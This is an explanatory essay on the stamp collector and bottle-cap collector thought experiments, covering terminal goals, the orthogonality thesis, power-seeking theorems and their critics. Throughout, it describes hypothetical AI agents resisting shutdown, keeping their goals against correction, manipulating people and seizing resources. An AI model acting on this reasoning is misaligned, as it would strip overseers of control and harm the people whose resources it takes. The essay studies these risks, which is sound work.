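# Stamp collectors and bottle-cap collectors: terminal goals in AI agents, and whether agents with different goals can coexist

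## The stamp collector, the bottle-cap collector and terminal goals

The stamp collector is an imaginary artificial intelligence (AI) with enormous abilities and one small goal, which is to have as many stamps as possible in its collection. Researchers and teachers use it to think about what a very capable system would do with a goal nobody would call evil. The best-known similar example is the paperclip maximiser, which does the same for paperclips. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced it in 2003, according to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025).

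Writers usually discuss such a machine on its own. Adding a second machine of the same kind, which collects bottle caps, raises the question of whether the two could share a world or whether one would have to destroy the other. In a short blog post, *Paperclip Maximizer vs Stamp Collector*, Panasenco asks whether a paperclip maximiser and a stamp collector would fight to the death or try to come to an agreement. Any answer depends on what it means for a machine to want stamps.

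### Hay's stamp collecting device

The computer scientist Nick Hay described the machine in an article, "The Stamp Collecting Device", and a biographical page, Lifeboat's *Nick J. Hay, M.S*, reproduces much of the text. A stamp collector who is also an AI enthusiast builds a device and connects it to the internet for one year. The device can only send and receive packets, the small blocks of data that carry everything from emails to software between computers. It contains a model of the universe. The model captures how likely each state of the world is, predicts the packets that will arrive and simulates the effects of the packets the device might send. For every possible sequence of packets, the model works out the final state of the world and counts the stamps collected. The device then sends the sequence with the highest count.

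Nothing in this design refers to harm, but "every possible sequence" includes fraudulent letters and computer viruses as well as polite bids at stamp auctions. The design has no rule that favours the bids, because it ranks sequences only by the number of stamps they produce. Hay expects the reader to object that infecting the internet for the sake of stamps is stupid, and that the device will realise its owner had something else in mind, look for a better goal, or settle for 170,000 stamps. (Whether one could write a goal that stops at some number is a separate question.) He answers that we know the complete design, and no part of it does any of this. "It doesn't think at all," he writes. It selects the output that leads to the most stamps, and the story ends with a world full of them.

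No physical computer could run Hay's device, because a single packet of 1,500 bytes can take 2 to the power of 12,000 different forms, and the device would have to check every sequence of packets for a year. It describes perfect planning for stamps and ignores the computation required. It is still useful because it shows that the goal matters at only one point, where the device counts stamps. If it counted bottle caps instead, its model would predict just as well and its search would be just as thorough, but it would collect bottle caps. The two collectors can be equally intelligent and differ in one line. Saying that either of them "wants" something is shorthand for how that line steers its choices, and doesn't imply that it has feelings.

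Robert Miles, who explains AI safety to the general public on YouTube, brought the stamp collector to a wide audience through the computing channel Computerphile. His eight-minute video uses "the deadly stamp collector" to illustrate the danger of assuming that general AI will resemble human intelligence. The episode database TheTVDB, in *Deadly Truth of General AI?* (2020), dates the video to 17 June 2015. In an interview for Clearer Thinking, *AI Safety and Solutions (with Robert Miles)* (2021), Miles contrasted a program that plays the board game Go with an agent that operates in the world at large, which helps to explain the word "deadly". The program plays far better than any human, but it can beat people only at Go, because the board is its whole world. For the agent, its owner's attempt to turn it off is something like an opponent's move, and the agent can plan around it.

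### The robot and its stamp counter

In *The Stamp Collector* (2015), AI safety researcher Nate Soares uses a parable to examine whether the stamp goal refers to stamps or to a number inside the machine. Some naive philosophers find a robot. Whenever they offer it a choice of trinkets, it takes the option that leads to the most stamps in its inventory. It ignores dice, sticks, aluminium cans and bottle caps unless it predicts that it can trade them for stamps within a turn or two. The philosophers name it the stamp collector.

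Then they learn that the robot is a program running on a processor, with a few sensors and an internal model of the world. One of them concludes that it can't be trying to collect real stamps, since the program has no access to the real inventory, and that it must be trying to raise a stamp counter somewhere in its memory.

The narrator tests that theory by finding the counter and a way to increase it, then offering the robot a choice between one stamp and ten points on the counter with no stamp. The robot takes the stamp. It still takes the stamp when the alternative is to raise the counter by a number too large to write out, or to set it to its maximum. The philosophers defend their theory by inventing another inner quantity, "stampyness", which the robot supposedly gains by refusing the points. The more points it refuses, the more stampyness they say it gains. This makes the theory compatible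 with any choice the robot could make, so it can't be used to predict what the robot will do.

In Soares's explanation, the program uses its sensor data to build a model of the world, which includes an estimate of how many stamps are in the inventory. It predicts the number of stamps that would follow from each available action and outputs the action with the highest prediction. When it evaluates the offer to tamper with the counter, it predicts a large number in memory and no new stamp in the inventory. Because it ranks actions by the inventory, the number in memory does not make the offer rank any higher. The program works through a representation of the stamps, just as a person hunting for lost keys works from a mental picture of them and would not accept a more vivid picture in place of the keys. Soares thinks that people make the philosophers' mistake about each other when they insist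 that a gift to charity, or a mother's leap in front of a car to save her child, must really be a way of getting pleasure.

The parable stipulates the robot's behaviour, so it is not evidence about how real machines behave. It establishes that a goal can concern the world even though the agent knows the world only through a model, and that a simple choice would distinguish such an agent from one that cares about its counter. Soares allows that one could build an agent that cares about its counter. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical design for a general agent that can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal.

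This difference matters a lot when two collectors share a world. A robot that cared only about a counter could, in principle, achieve its goal inside its own memory, but one that cares about stamps needs materials such as paper and ink from the same world where the bottle-cap collector is working.

### Terminal goals, utility functions and maximisers

Miles tells the podcast host Ben Byford that an agent is a thing that has a goal and chooses its actions to further it (Byford and Miles (2021), in *AGI Safety and Alignment with Robert Miles*). A thermostat barely qualifies. A chess program and a system that sends packets across a network for some purpose are better examples.

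A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom and many other philosophers call this a "final goal". An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps achieve a terminal goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example that people care about fun and delicious food for their own sake but manufacture plastic because it is useful. For Soares's robot, stamps are the terminal goal, and getting a bottle cap is an instrumental goal only as long as somebody will swap a stamp for it. For a bottle-cap collector, bottle caps are the terminal goal and getting a stamp can be an instrumental one. Agents with very different terminal goals may still share many instrumental goals, a tendency that researchers call instrumental convergence.

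A small example makes it possible to put numbers on this. Suppose that the world contains 100 units of resources, and that each unit can become one stamp or one bottle cap, but not both. If s units become stamps and c units become caps, then s + c can be at most 100. A utility function is a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, so that the agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers. The simplest utility functions for the two collectors are:

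- stamp collector: U(s, c) = s
- bottle-cap collector: V(s, c) = c

The stamp collector gives a world of 60 stamps and 40 caps a score of 60, while the bottle-cap collector gives it 40. The stamp collector gives a world of 100 caps and no stamps a score of zero.

Agents seldom know exactly what an action will lead to. A maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability given the action. Suppose one plan yields 40 stamps for certain, and another has an even chance of yielding 90 stamps or none. The second plan has an expected utility of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 0 = 45, so a stamp maximiser with the utility function above picks it, though a human collector might well prefer the certain 40.

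### Can a terminal goal be stupid?

Many viewers of the Computerphile video thought the device was stupid. Some commented that a machine without complex goals, or without the ability to choose its own, does not count as highly intelligent. Others expected a superintelligent machine to be better than humans at moral reasoning, so they saw no cause for worry. Miles answered them in a later video on his own channel.

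Miles begins with David Hume's distinction between "is" and "ought". Facts alone never settle what to do; you also need at least one aim. "It is snowing, so you ought to put on a coat" relies on the unstated aim of not freezing. Miles defines intelligence as effectiveness in pursuing goals, which he says comes from being good at answering factual questions about what the world is like and what would follow from different actions.

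Calling something stupid requires a standard that it fails to meet. For beliefs, the standard is evidence, so it is stupid to think the day is warm and sunny when there is a snowman outside the window. For actions, the standard is the agent's goals. Walking into the snow without a coat is foolish for someone who wants to keep warm but sensible for someone who has just come out of a sauna. Instrumental goals are judged by how well they serve terminal goals. Looking for a pogo stick is a poor way to reach a distant town, though perhaps a good way to have fun. But a terminal goal serves no further goal, so there is no such standard for it to fail. Miles argues that collecting stamps at the expense of everything else looks idiotic to people because it would be a terrible way to get what people want, and the collector does not want those things. By the collector's ranking, most human pursuits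 are just as pointless because they produce so few stamps.

He gives a similar reply on morality. Working out what is right doesn't make an agent want to do it, so the collector might understand human ethics perfectly and use that understanding only to manipulate people to get stamps.

Miles admits that this argument depends on a definition of intelligence. Anyone is free to reserve the word for agents with worthier aims, but a machine that can outwit everyone who tries to turn it off can still do so, whatever they call it. Yudkowsky makes the same reply to philosophers who favour "thick" definitions of intelligence, under which an agent only counts as intelligent if its ends are reasonable.

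Some philosophers think that ends can be criticized. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything he will suffer on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, and Parfit thought this preference irrational. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) takes no side on that, because the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning. So Miles's claim is stronger than it has to be. Even if a passion for stamps is irrational in Parfit's sense, anyone trying to predict what the collector will do next still has to take its skill into account.

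### The orthogonality thesis and its critics

The thought experiments depend on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at more or less every point on the graph. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind may lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

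An agent that examines its goal needs a criterion to judge it by, and the one it has comes from that same goal. This is the difficulty with the usual objection that a truly intelligent agent would see that its goal is pointless and drop it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a paperclip producer that considers switching to thumbtacks and needs some way to judge which goal is better. The measure it has is the number of paperclips. In the world of 100 units, a stamp collector that keeps its goal can foresee up to 100 stamps. If it rewrites itself as a bottle-cap collector, it can foresee 100 caps and no stamps. It evaluates the rewrite with its old utility function, so the rewrite scores zero. More intelligence would make the forecast more accurate without changing the score. Yudkowsky compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that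 would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he can see what he would do after taking it. Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes have reason to alter its own goals, for instance when other agents can see those goals.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind devoted to paperclips need not have a defect that limits its intelligence. He imagines aliens who credibly offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty planning how to make vast numbers of them while still meeting needs such as eating. An agent that makes paperclips unpaid, because it wants them, faces the same planning problem. On his account, the weak form of the thesis is that such an agent exists among all possible designs. The strong form adds that the agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of its own nature, and that it can plan at least as well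 as someone working for the aliens' money.

Hay's device mainly supports the weak form. It belongs to a class of agents that can be specified completely if we ignore limits on computing power, and in such agents the goal is clearly a replaceable part. A critic could answer that minds we can actually build might be different. Yudkowsky knows of no reason why a machine that maximises worthwhile happiness should have a practical version while a paperclip maximiser has none. His argument shifts the burden of proof to the critic but doesn't prove the critic wrong.

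A more philosophical objection is that nobody can fully understand what is right without being moved to do it. If this were true of every possible mind, a sufficiently intelligent stamp collector's motives would change as it learned. Yudkowsky accepts that the orthogonality thesis contradicts this universal claim, and he rejects the claim. Bostrom thinks the two might be compatible, because an agent could be excellent at planning but lack the ability to fully understand moral facts.

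The philosophers Müller and Cannon raise a different objection, which concerns the meaning of "intelligence". They argue that instrumental intelligence is skill at reaching given goals, whereas general intelligence might include the ability to reflect on the goals themselves, and that an argument fails if it switches from one meaning to the other. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is just what a machine needs to maximise paperclips. He adds that such a machine would still reflect on its goals a good deal, because it has to work out which instrumental goals serve its final one. This seems right, but reflecting on means is narrower than the reflection Müller and Cannon have in mind, and the reply to them ultimately depends on what criterion a machine could use to judge its final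 goal.

The most recent objection is biological. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved in organisms that had to survive, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs, so evolved intelligence is full of values from the start. Bostrom would probably agree about organisms, since he expects an evolved alien to care about things like food, injury and offspring. But he contrasts such an alien with an artificial mind, which need not care about any of them.

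The biological argument gives some reason to doubt that AI research is likely to produce a stamp collector. The orthogonality thesis claims only that such an agent is possible, not that one is likely. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't even imply that it is easy in practice to give a machine a chosen goal. Whether present AI systems have terminal goals at all is a question for experiments. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) draws the modest practical lesson that beneficial goals do not emerge automatically as a system gets smarter, so its designers should build them in.

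### Why stamps and bottle caps

Trivial goals have a drawback as teaching examples because people find them silly, as Miles's commenters did. By February 2017 he was moving from his "Killer Stamp Collector" to something more concrete, according to TheTVDB's *General AI Won't Want You To Fix its Code* (2020). The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls its own examples unrealistic, including an AI that calculates digits of pi, and describes a realistic AI as having all sorts of strange goals.

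The two collectors are useful examples because they explain the danger without malice. People easily read human passions into things that have none. Bostrom borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky, who points to old science fiction magazine covers that showed monstrous aliens carrying off attractive women, as if a giant insect would find the same women attractive as the artist did. A story about a dangerous machine invites the same error, since readers can imagine that the machine hates people or lusts for power. It is hard to read the stamp collector that way, because its goal doesn't refer to people, and if it takes them apart for materials, it does so only to make more stamps.

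The stamp collector isn't opposed to bottle caps either. In the world of 100 units, it assigns the number 60 both to 60 stamps with 40 caps and to 60 stamps with 40 unused units, so it places no value on the absence of caps. It would melt down a bottle cap only for the material.

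## Why an agent with a trivial goal wants resources

Suppose the stamp collector has the world of 100 units to itself. It starts with 10 units, and the other 90 are unclaimed. Its goal concerns only stamps, so any interest in money, electricity or its own survival must come from that goal and some assumptions about its situation. Most disputes about such agents are about those assumptions.

### From buying stamps to gathering matter

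The collector starts by buying stamps and keeps buying them because its goal has no limit. The thousandth stamp counts as much as the first. A collector that wanted one particular stamp would have no obvious reason to buy more after getting it, although agents with limited goals can still seek more resources than those goals seem to require.

When the money runs out, the collector can earn more. This helps only if it has enough time left, because it collects nothing while it earns. Suppose that each week it can either turn everything it holds into stamps or use what it holds to gather an equal number of unclaimed units, without consuming anything. With one week left, its best plan yields 10 stamps. With two weeks it gathers first and then makes 20, with three weeks it makes 40, and with four it makes 80. With five weeks, it spends the first four claiming the whole world and the last making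 100 stamps, so someone who watched only the first four weeks would see no sign that it wanted stamps.

An agent may keep gathering resources even if it cares far less about the future than the present. Bostrom considers an agent that discounts future resources exponentially, so that distant gains count for almost nothing today. Its territory can't grow fast enough to make up for the discount, because nothing travels faster than light. But the same discount applies to the resources it would use to launch a spaceship 100 million years from now.

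Eventually the collector will have bought all the stamps for sale, and to get more it will have to have them printed. This requires a goal that counts new stamps as well as old ones, and a wide range of possible actions. A program that can only bid on one auction site can't get stamps printed. Hay's device could only send packets, but it could use them to order paper and hire printers.

Printing stamps on a large scale takes energy and matter. Bostrom argues that with mature technology, matter and free energy could serve almost any goal and would take very little effort to acquire. Launching a single self-reproducing space probe could give an agent access to a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use resources from the rest of the cosmos to build defences and computers for planning. An agent without such technology may find that expansion uses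 more resources than it gains. If the collector had to use 15 units of resources to gather 10, it would do better to turn what it has into stamps.

Better tools and better thinking are useful for the same reason, but only up to a point. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of a creature with little need for intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

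The collector also has a reason to stay in operation, because it can't carry out the rest of its plan if someone switches it off, and it predicts that there will then be fewer stamps. If its owner offered to replace it with a faster machine that had the same goal, it would have a reason to accept. Bostrom makes a similar point about software that can copy itself, which need not value any particular body. He thinks that keeping the goal is in a sense more fundamental than surviving. The collector keeps its goal because it judges any change by the stamps it expects, as it did with the rewrite that would have turned it into a bottle-cap collector. An agent might still have reasons to change its goals in some cases. It might delete a part of its utility function that takes a lot of storage and will almost never apply, or adopt keeping promises as a new final goal so that others will trust it.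 The second case doesn't apply to the collector yet, because there is nobody for it to make promises to.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The same derivation applies to a bottle-cap collector, with a metal press in place of the printing press. Steve Omohundro made the general argument in 2008, and *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) summarises it. A paperclip maximiser has incentives to preserve itself, keep its goal and amass resources, for the same reasons as the stamp collector. Omohundro called these incentives "basic AI drives" and thought that most highly capable systems would have them, whatever their design.

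Omohundro defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which leaves open that designers could prevent it. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests that the agent feels an urge. He gives the example of filling in a tax return, which helps people with many different aims by keeping them out of trouble, though we wouldn't normally say that humans have a drive to do it.

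In his instrumental convergence thesis of 2012, Bostrom argues that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. The thesis is about what many agents would do in many situations, so one agent that wants to be switched off does not refute it.

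We might expect the stamp collector to get hold of paper even if we can't foresee how. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point about chess, in answer to the common objection that nobody can predict what a mind far cleverer than ours would do. Someone who plays a much stronger program can't tell which piece it will move next, but can be very confident that it will win.

Others accept that prediction is possible but expect a better outcome. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite Mark Waser, who argued that cooperation and trade are also convergent instrumental goals and that intelligent systems will therefore become ethical. They also cite Frank Tipler, who thought resources were so abundant that powerful machines would leave humanity alone. Deciding between these forecasts requires knowing exactly when an agent would leave something alone.

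### When an agent strips a region it does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to find out. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region and allocates resources from a common pool. Its resources determine which actions are open to it, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent has a utility function for each region, and its total utility is the sum over all regions in their final states:

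U(s₁, …, sₙ) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent picks the feasible strategy with the highest total utility. It is *indifferent* to a region if its utility for that region is the same whatever state the region is in. It can still use materials from such a region in the others.

The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a course of action within one region that may tie up some resources but always gives them back, and at some point yields new ones. Building solar panels is an example, since it takes energy but the panels later return more than was used. Three theorems follow, with short proofs.

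1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there fits in with some optimal strategy, then at least one optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
2. If those resources would also let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it possibly could without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from the region.
3. The same holds for an agent that does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose by changing the region's state.

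In the world of 100 units, suppose 60 units are in the collector's workshop and 40 are in a meadow. The collector is indifferent to the meadow, and harvesting it ties up 5 units of machinery, which the collector gets back. The collector can make at most 60 stamps without the meadow and 100 with it, so by the second theorem every optimal strategy takes something from the meadow. Now suppose the collector cares somewhat about the meadow, and the difference between the meadow's best and worst states is worth 30 stamps to it. The collector still harvests, because 100 is more than 60 + 30. If the difference were worth 50 stamps, 100 would be less than 60 + 50, and the theorem would no longer guarantee any harvesting.

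The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes some resources, not all of them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's example, the Bit Universe, comes closer to showing that an agent would take everything. Every region is a row of cells, and each cell contains a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain one unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it gives each region a weight.

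If a region has weight zero, and there are enough 0s to improve elsewhere, every optimal strategy burns all of that region's cells or all but one. A strategy that left two cells unburned while a 0 remained in another region wouldn't be optimal, because the agent could burn one of the two and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. Giving the region a positive weight doesn't preserve it either, because the agent then turns the cells into 1s or burns them, and leaves at most one 0. An inhabitant who liked the old pattern of 0s and 1s would lose it in both cases.

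In this model, plentiful resources elsewhere don't give the agent a reason to skip the meadow, so Tipler's forecast fails. The agent skips the meadow only if harvesting it would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be true of the Earth, where a square metre of land receives on the order of 10 million joules of sunlight a day. Waser's forecast holds only while the agent gains more by trading than by taking things by force.

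In "Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals", Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious to find the theorems trivial. They also acknowledge the model's limits. The agent knows everything it needs to know and finds the best strategy without effort, which no real system could do. It also stands outside the world it acts on, so the model handles survival only clumsily. The model therefore shows what a capable maximiser would do if it could work out how, but not when a real program would start to behave that way.

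### Keeping more outcomes open

In the Bit Universe, the agent's goal is known. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what to expect from an agent whose goal is unknown. They work with Markov decision processes, the standard framework of reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. A policy specifies an action for each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward over time. Later rewards may count for less, according to a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

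A small decision tree shows the idea. Nobody knows what a certain collector collects. It first chooses whether to switch itself off permanently or stay on. If it stays on, it can make stamps or bottle caps.

```
start
 ├── off ──── A: the world stays as it is
 └── on
      ├── B: a world full of stamps
      └── C: a world full of bottle caps
```

If the collector gives the three outcomes different rewards, it can rank them in six ways. A comes first in two of the rankings, and B or C comes first in the other four, so staying on is the best first move in four of the six. This is because staying on can lead to two of the outcomes and the other move to only one, not because of anything special about stamps or caps.

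Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it in a given state, they take the best total reward the agent could obtain from there, V\*, subtract the reward R for the state it is already in, and average over the possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The first factor keeps the number from growing without limit when the agent is very patient. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A collector that has switched itself off gets an average reward of 1/2. A collector that is on can pick the better of two states, and the larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3. By this measure, the collector has more power when it is on.

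Their theorems generalise the tree example. If every option the agent has in one state has a counterpart in another state, once we relabel the states, then the second state gives the agent at least as much power for most reward functions. If two actions lead into separate parts of the environment, and one part contains a relabelled copy of the other, then for most reward functions the action that leads to the larger part is at least as likely to be optimal. To define "most", one takes any beliefs about the agent's rewards, shuffles the rewards among the states in every possible way and counts how many of the shuffled versions favour each side. In many models, being switched off is a single state with no way out, so for most reward functions an optimal policy avoids it.

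The word "most" also means that the result has exceptions. If an agent is rewarded only for being off, switching off is optimal, and on a measure of power that uses this reward alone, the off state has the most power. We know the stamp collector's goal, so we can see that it would stay on without a theorem about most goals. Money, energy and land do not appear in the theorems. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies for very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

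### From useful to pursued

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue resources from the claim that resources would be useful to them. The philosopher David Thorstad objects to this inference in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). He observes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that AI threatens humanity needs the even stronger claim that a wide range of agents would pursue power so far that people permanently lost control of their future. Thorstad argues that neither the region model nor the results of Turner and colleagues establishes this.

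His objection is strong against predictions about AI systems in general, but weaker against predictions about the stamp collector. The collector by definition has only one goal, so it has no concern for fairness to weigh against the money. A capable maximiser with a single unlimited goal will pursue useful resources if taking them is the best available way to get more stamps. An agent with several goals may leave useful resources alone, because taking them could set back one goal more than it advances another.

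Thorstad also asks why a designer would build an agent that gives the human region a low weight. The weights in the Bit Universe come from outside the model, and with a high enough weight the agent would bring resources into the region where people live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares would reply that even a favoured region ends up full of 1s, whatever its inhabitants wanted. That reply depends on the claim that human preferences are complicated and unlikely to match whatever the agent measures. Thorstad fairly points out that the theorems do not support this claim. One can accept all three theorems without knowing whether designers can specify a goal that people could live with.

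Another philosopher, Nathaniel Sharadin, attacks the first half of Bostrom's thesis, the claim that extreme amounts of resources help with almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, he concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some stated alternative. Promoting a goal naturally means making success more likely, but this can't simply mean more likely than if the agent did nothing. Suppose a job applicant is certain to get the job if he does nothing and certain to lose it if he sends a follow-up letter. Doing nothing promotes his goal, even though it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

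The choice of alternative then makes a great difference. Almost whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it if he eats people than if he eats poison, but this matters only if he has to choose between the two. Similarly, extreme resources are better than no resources for almost any goal, but few agents will face that choice, and guaranteeing every agent a moderate income would ensure that none do. The more worrying claim is that extreme resources are better than moderate ones. Sharadin thinks this is false for a great many goals, such as buying a stick of gum at the corner shop, for which a million dollars is no better than one dollar.

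This is a good objection to a claim about almost all goals, but the stamp collector's goal isn't like the stick of gum. In the 100-unit world, 10 units make 10 stamps and 100 units make 100, and the collector prefers 100 stamps even if someone offers it a moderate income. Sharadin's argument shows how much the earlier derivation depended on the goal being unlimited.

### Does counting goals tell us anything?

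The results of Turner and colleagues depend on counting goals, and the count depends on how one describes the environment. Thorstad illustrates this by replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. In the tree above, replacing A with ten kinds of sheep-counting would put ten outcomes behind "off" and two behind "on".

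Thorstad thinks that defenders of the theorem have two replies, and that both have problems. They can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them about equally. But this reply requires knowing how the agent values things, which counting states was supposed to make unnecessary. Or they can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then there is an easy way to make those agents harmless. The first reply seems better, because the stamp collector would stay out of Dreamland, which has no stamps however many states it has.

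Dmitri Gallow, also a philosopher, examined what an agent would tend to do if we assume very little about its desires. As Thorstad reports his results, such an agent may tend to keep its options open, keep its present goals and leave less of the future to chance. These biases shift the odds of what an agent with unknown desires will choose, but they don't guarantee what any particular agent will choose. They also fall well short of a tendency to take power from humans. Gallow argues that taking power might close off options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. A bias towards keeping an option open is also weaker than a bias towards making it as secure as possible.

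### When power predicts behaviour

Gallow also complains about how "power" is defined. If it just means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then power is obviously useful, and the claim is too empty to be interesting. Christian Tarsney quotes this complaint in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and tries to give the idea more content. He describes an agent's position by the set of *lotteries* it can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He then imagines an expected-utility maximiser with random goals, assuming only that no outcome is favoured in advance, no pattern of preferences is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

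Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some others, the random agent is more likely to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and will even accept some risk to get there. More money, energy or computing power might extend an agent's choices in this way, though he admits that this idealises a good deal. The same reasoning applies to survival, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing.

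Real choices usually give an agent some options and remove others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases no measure of power can rank every pair of positions in a way that predicts what the random agent will do. A version of his example with four outcomes shows why. In the first position, the agent can eliminate one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/6 each. An agent that dislikes one outcome and is equally happy with the rest should take the first position, which guarantees it a good outcome, where the second gives it one with probability 5/6. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the rest should take the second, where its chance is 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither position simply has more power, so to predict the choice, one has to know what kind of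 preferences the agent is likely to have.

Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that has it can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position can be better for any goal about outcomes. Nearly absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts a lot about an agent with a good chance of such power, unless seeking it has serious drawbacks or the agent already expects to do very well without it. It may predict much less about agents in a crowded world, where even the strongest can't expect to get close to absolute power and seeking more power is dangerous.

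The critics do not refute the basic observation that resources are useful for most goals, at least compared with having none. For an unlimited goal like the stamp collector's, more resources are nearly always better. Whether a given agent will seize them depends on whether its goal has a limit, how far ahead it plans, what else it cares about, whether it is able to take them, and what it would lose by doing so. The thought experiment is set up so that a stamp collector with no rival meets every condition for seizing them. A second collector changes what the first could lose. Bostrom says that when an agent may face equally powerful competitors, strategy complicates its reasons "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend".

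## How two unrelated goals come to conflict

When the bottle-cap collector joins the stamp collector in the world of 100 units, every cap it makes uses up a unit that could have become a stamp. Neither machine's goal involves the other's objects, but the two goals require different uses of the same material. How badly the machines conflict depends on how their goals are related and how much there is of the resources both need.

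### Opposed, unrelated and shared goals

Suppose the stamp collector keeps its utility function, U(s, c) = s, and the second agent has one of these:

- opposed goal: V(s, c) = −s, so it wants as few stamps as possible
- unrelated goal: V(s, c) = c, so it wants bottle caps and is indifferent to stamps
- shared goal: V(s, c) = s, so it wants stamps to exist, whoever makes or keeps them

When two agents have opposed goals, their utilities add up to zero in every outcome. Each extra stamp raises the stamp collector's utility by 1 and lowers the stamp hater's by 1, so no change could suit both. The stamp hater would burn stamps even if billions of units lay unused, whereas a bottle-cap collector would have no reason to.

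Game theorists call a situation constant-sum, or loosely zero-sum, if the players' scores always add up to the same total. People also call theft zero-sum, since it moves property without creating any. *Zero sum is a misnomer* objects that the technical term applies to utilities, and that a zero-sum transfer of resources is often far from zero-sum in utility. The two collectors come close to a constant-sum game as long as they use every unit, because then s + c = 100. But if they ruin 20 units in a fight and finish with 40 stamps and 40 caps, both are worse off than with 50 of each. Unlike the stamp collector and the stamp hater, they share an interest in avoiding waste.

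Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify multi-agent settings in much the same way. Agents with exactly the same objectives are in a common-interest game, agents with different but overlapping objectives are in a mixed-motive game, and agents with completely opposed objectives are in a constant-sum game. The collectors are in a mixed-motive game, though their goals overlap only in that both lose from waste. Hammond and colleagues think the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive.

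They pair each of these settings with a way it can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate (miscoordination), agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that people want to compete, as in a market, may cooperate instead (collusion). They define conflict unusually broadly, as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that is off the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could do better without another doing worse. This includes wars, lawsuits and the exhaustion of a common natural resource. In the 100-unit world, the frontier is every outcome where s + c = 100. Ending with 40 stamps and 40 caps is therefore a conflict, but ending with 90 stamps and 10 caps isn't, even if the stamp collector seized most of its units by force without breaking anything. In the ordinary sense, the collectors' interests conflict over every unit, whether or not they waste any.

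Two agents that run the same program do not necessarily share a goal. Hammond and colleagues contrast two agents who both want a prize that only one can win with two teammates who win or lose together. The competitors have symmetric goals, but only the teammates have identical preferences over outcomes. The original stamp collector wants stamps in its own collection. If a second hobbyist built an exact copy, it would want stamps in the second hobbyist's collection, and the two machines would compete for the same 100 units. For the first machine, this rival would be no better than one that collects bottle caps.

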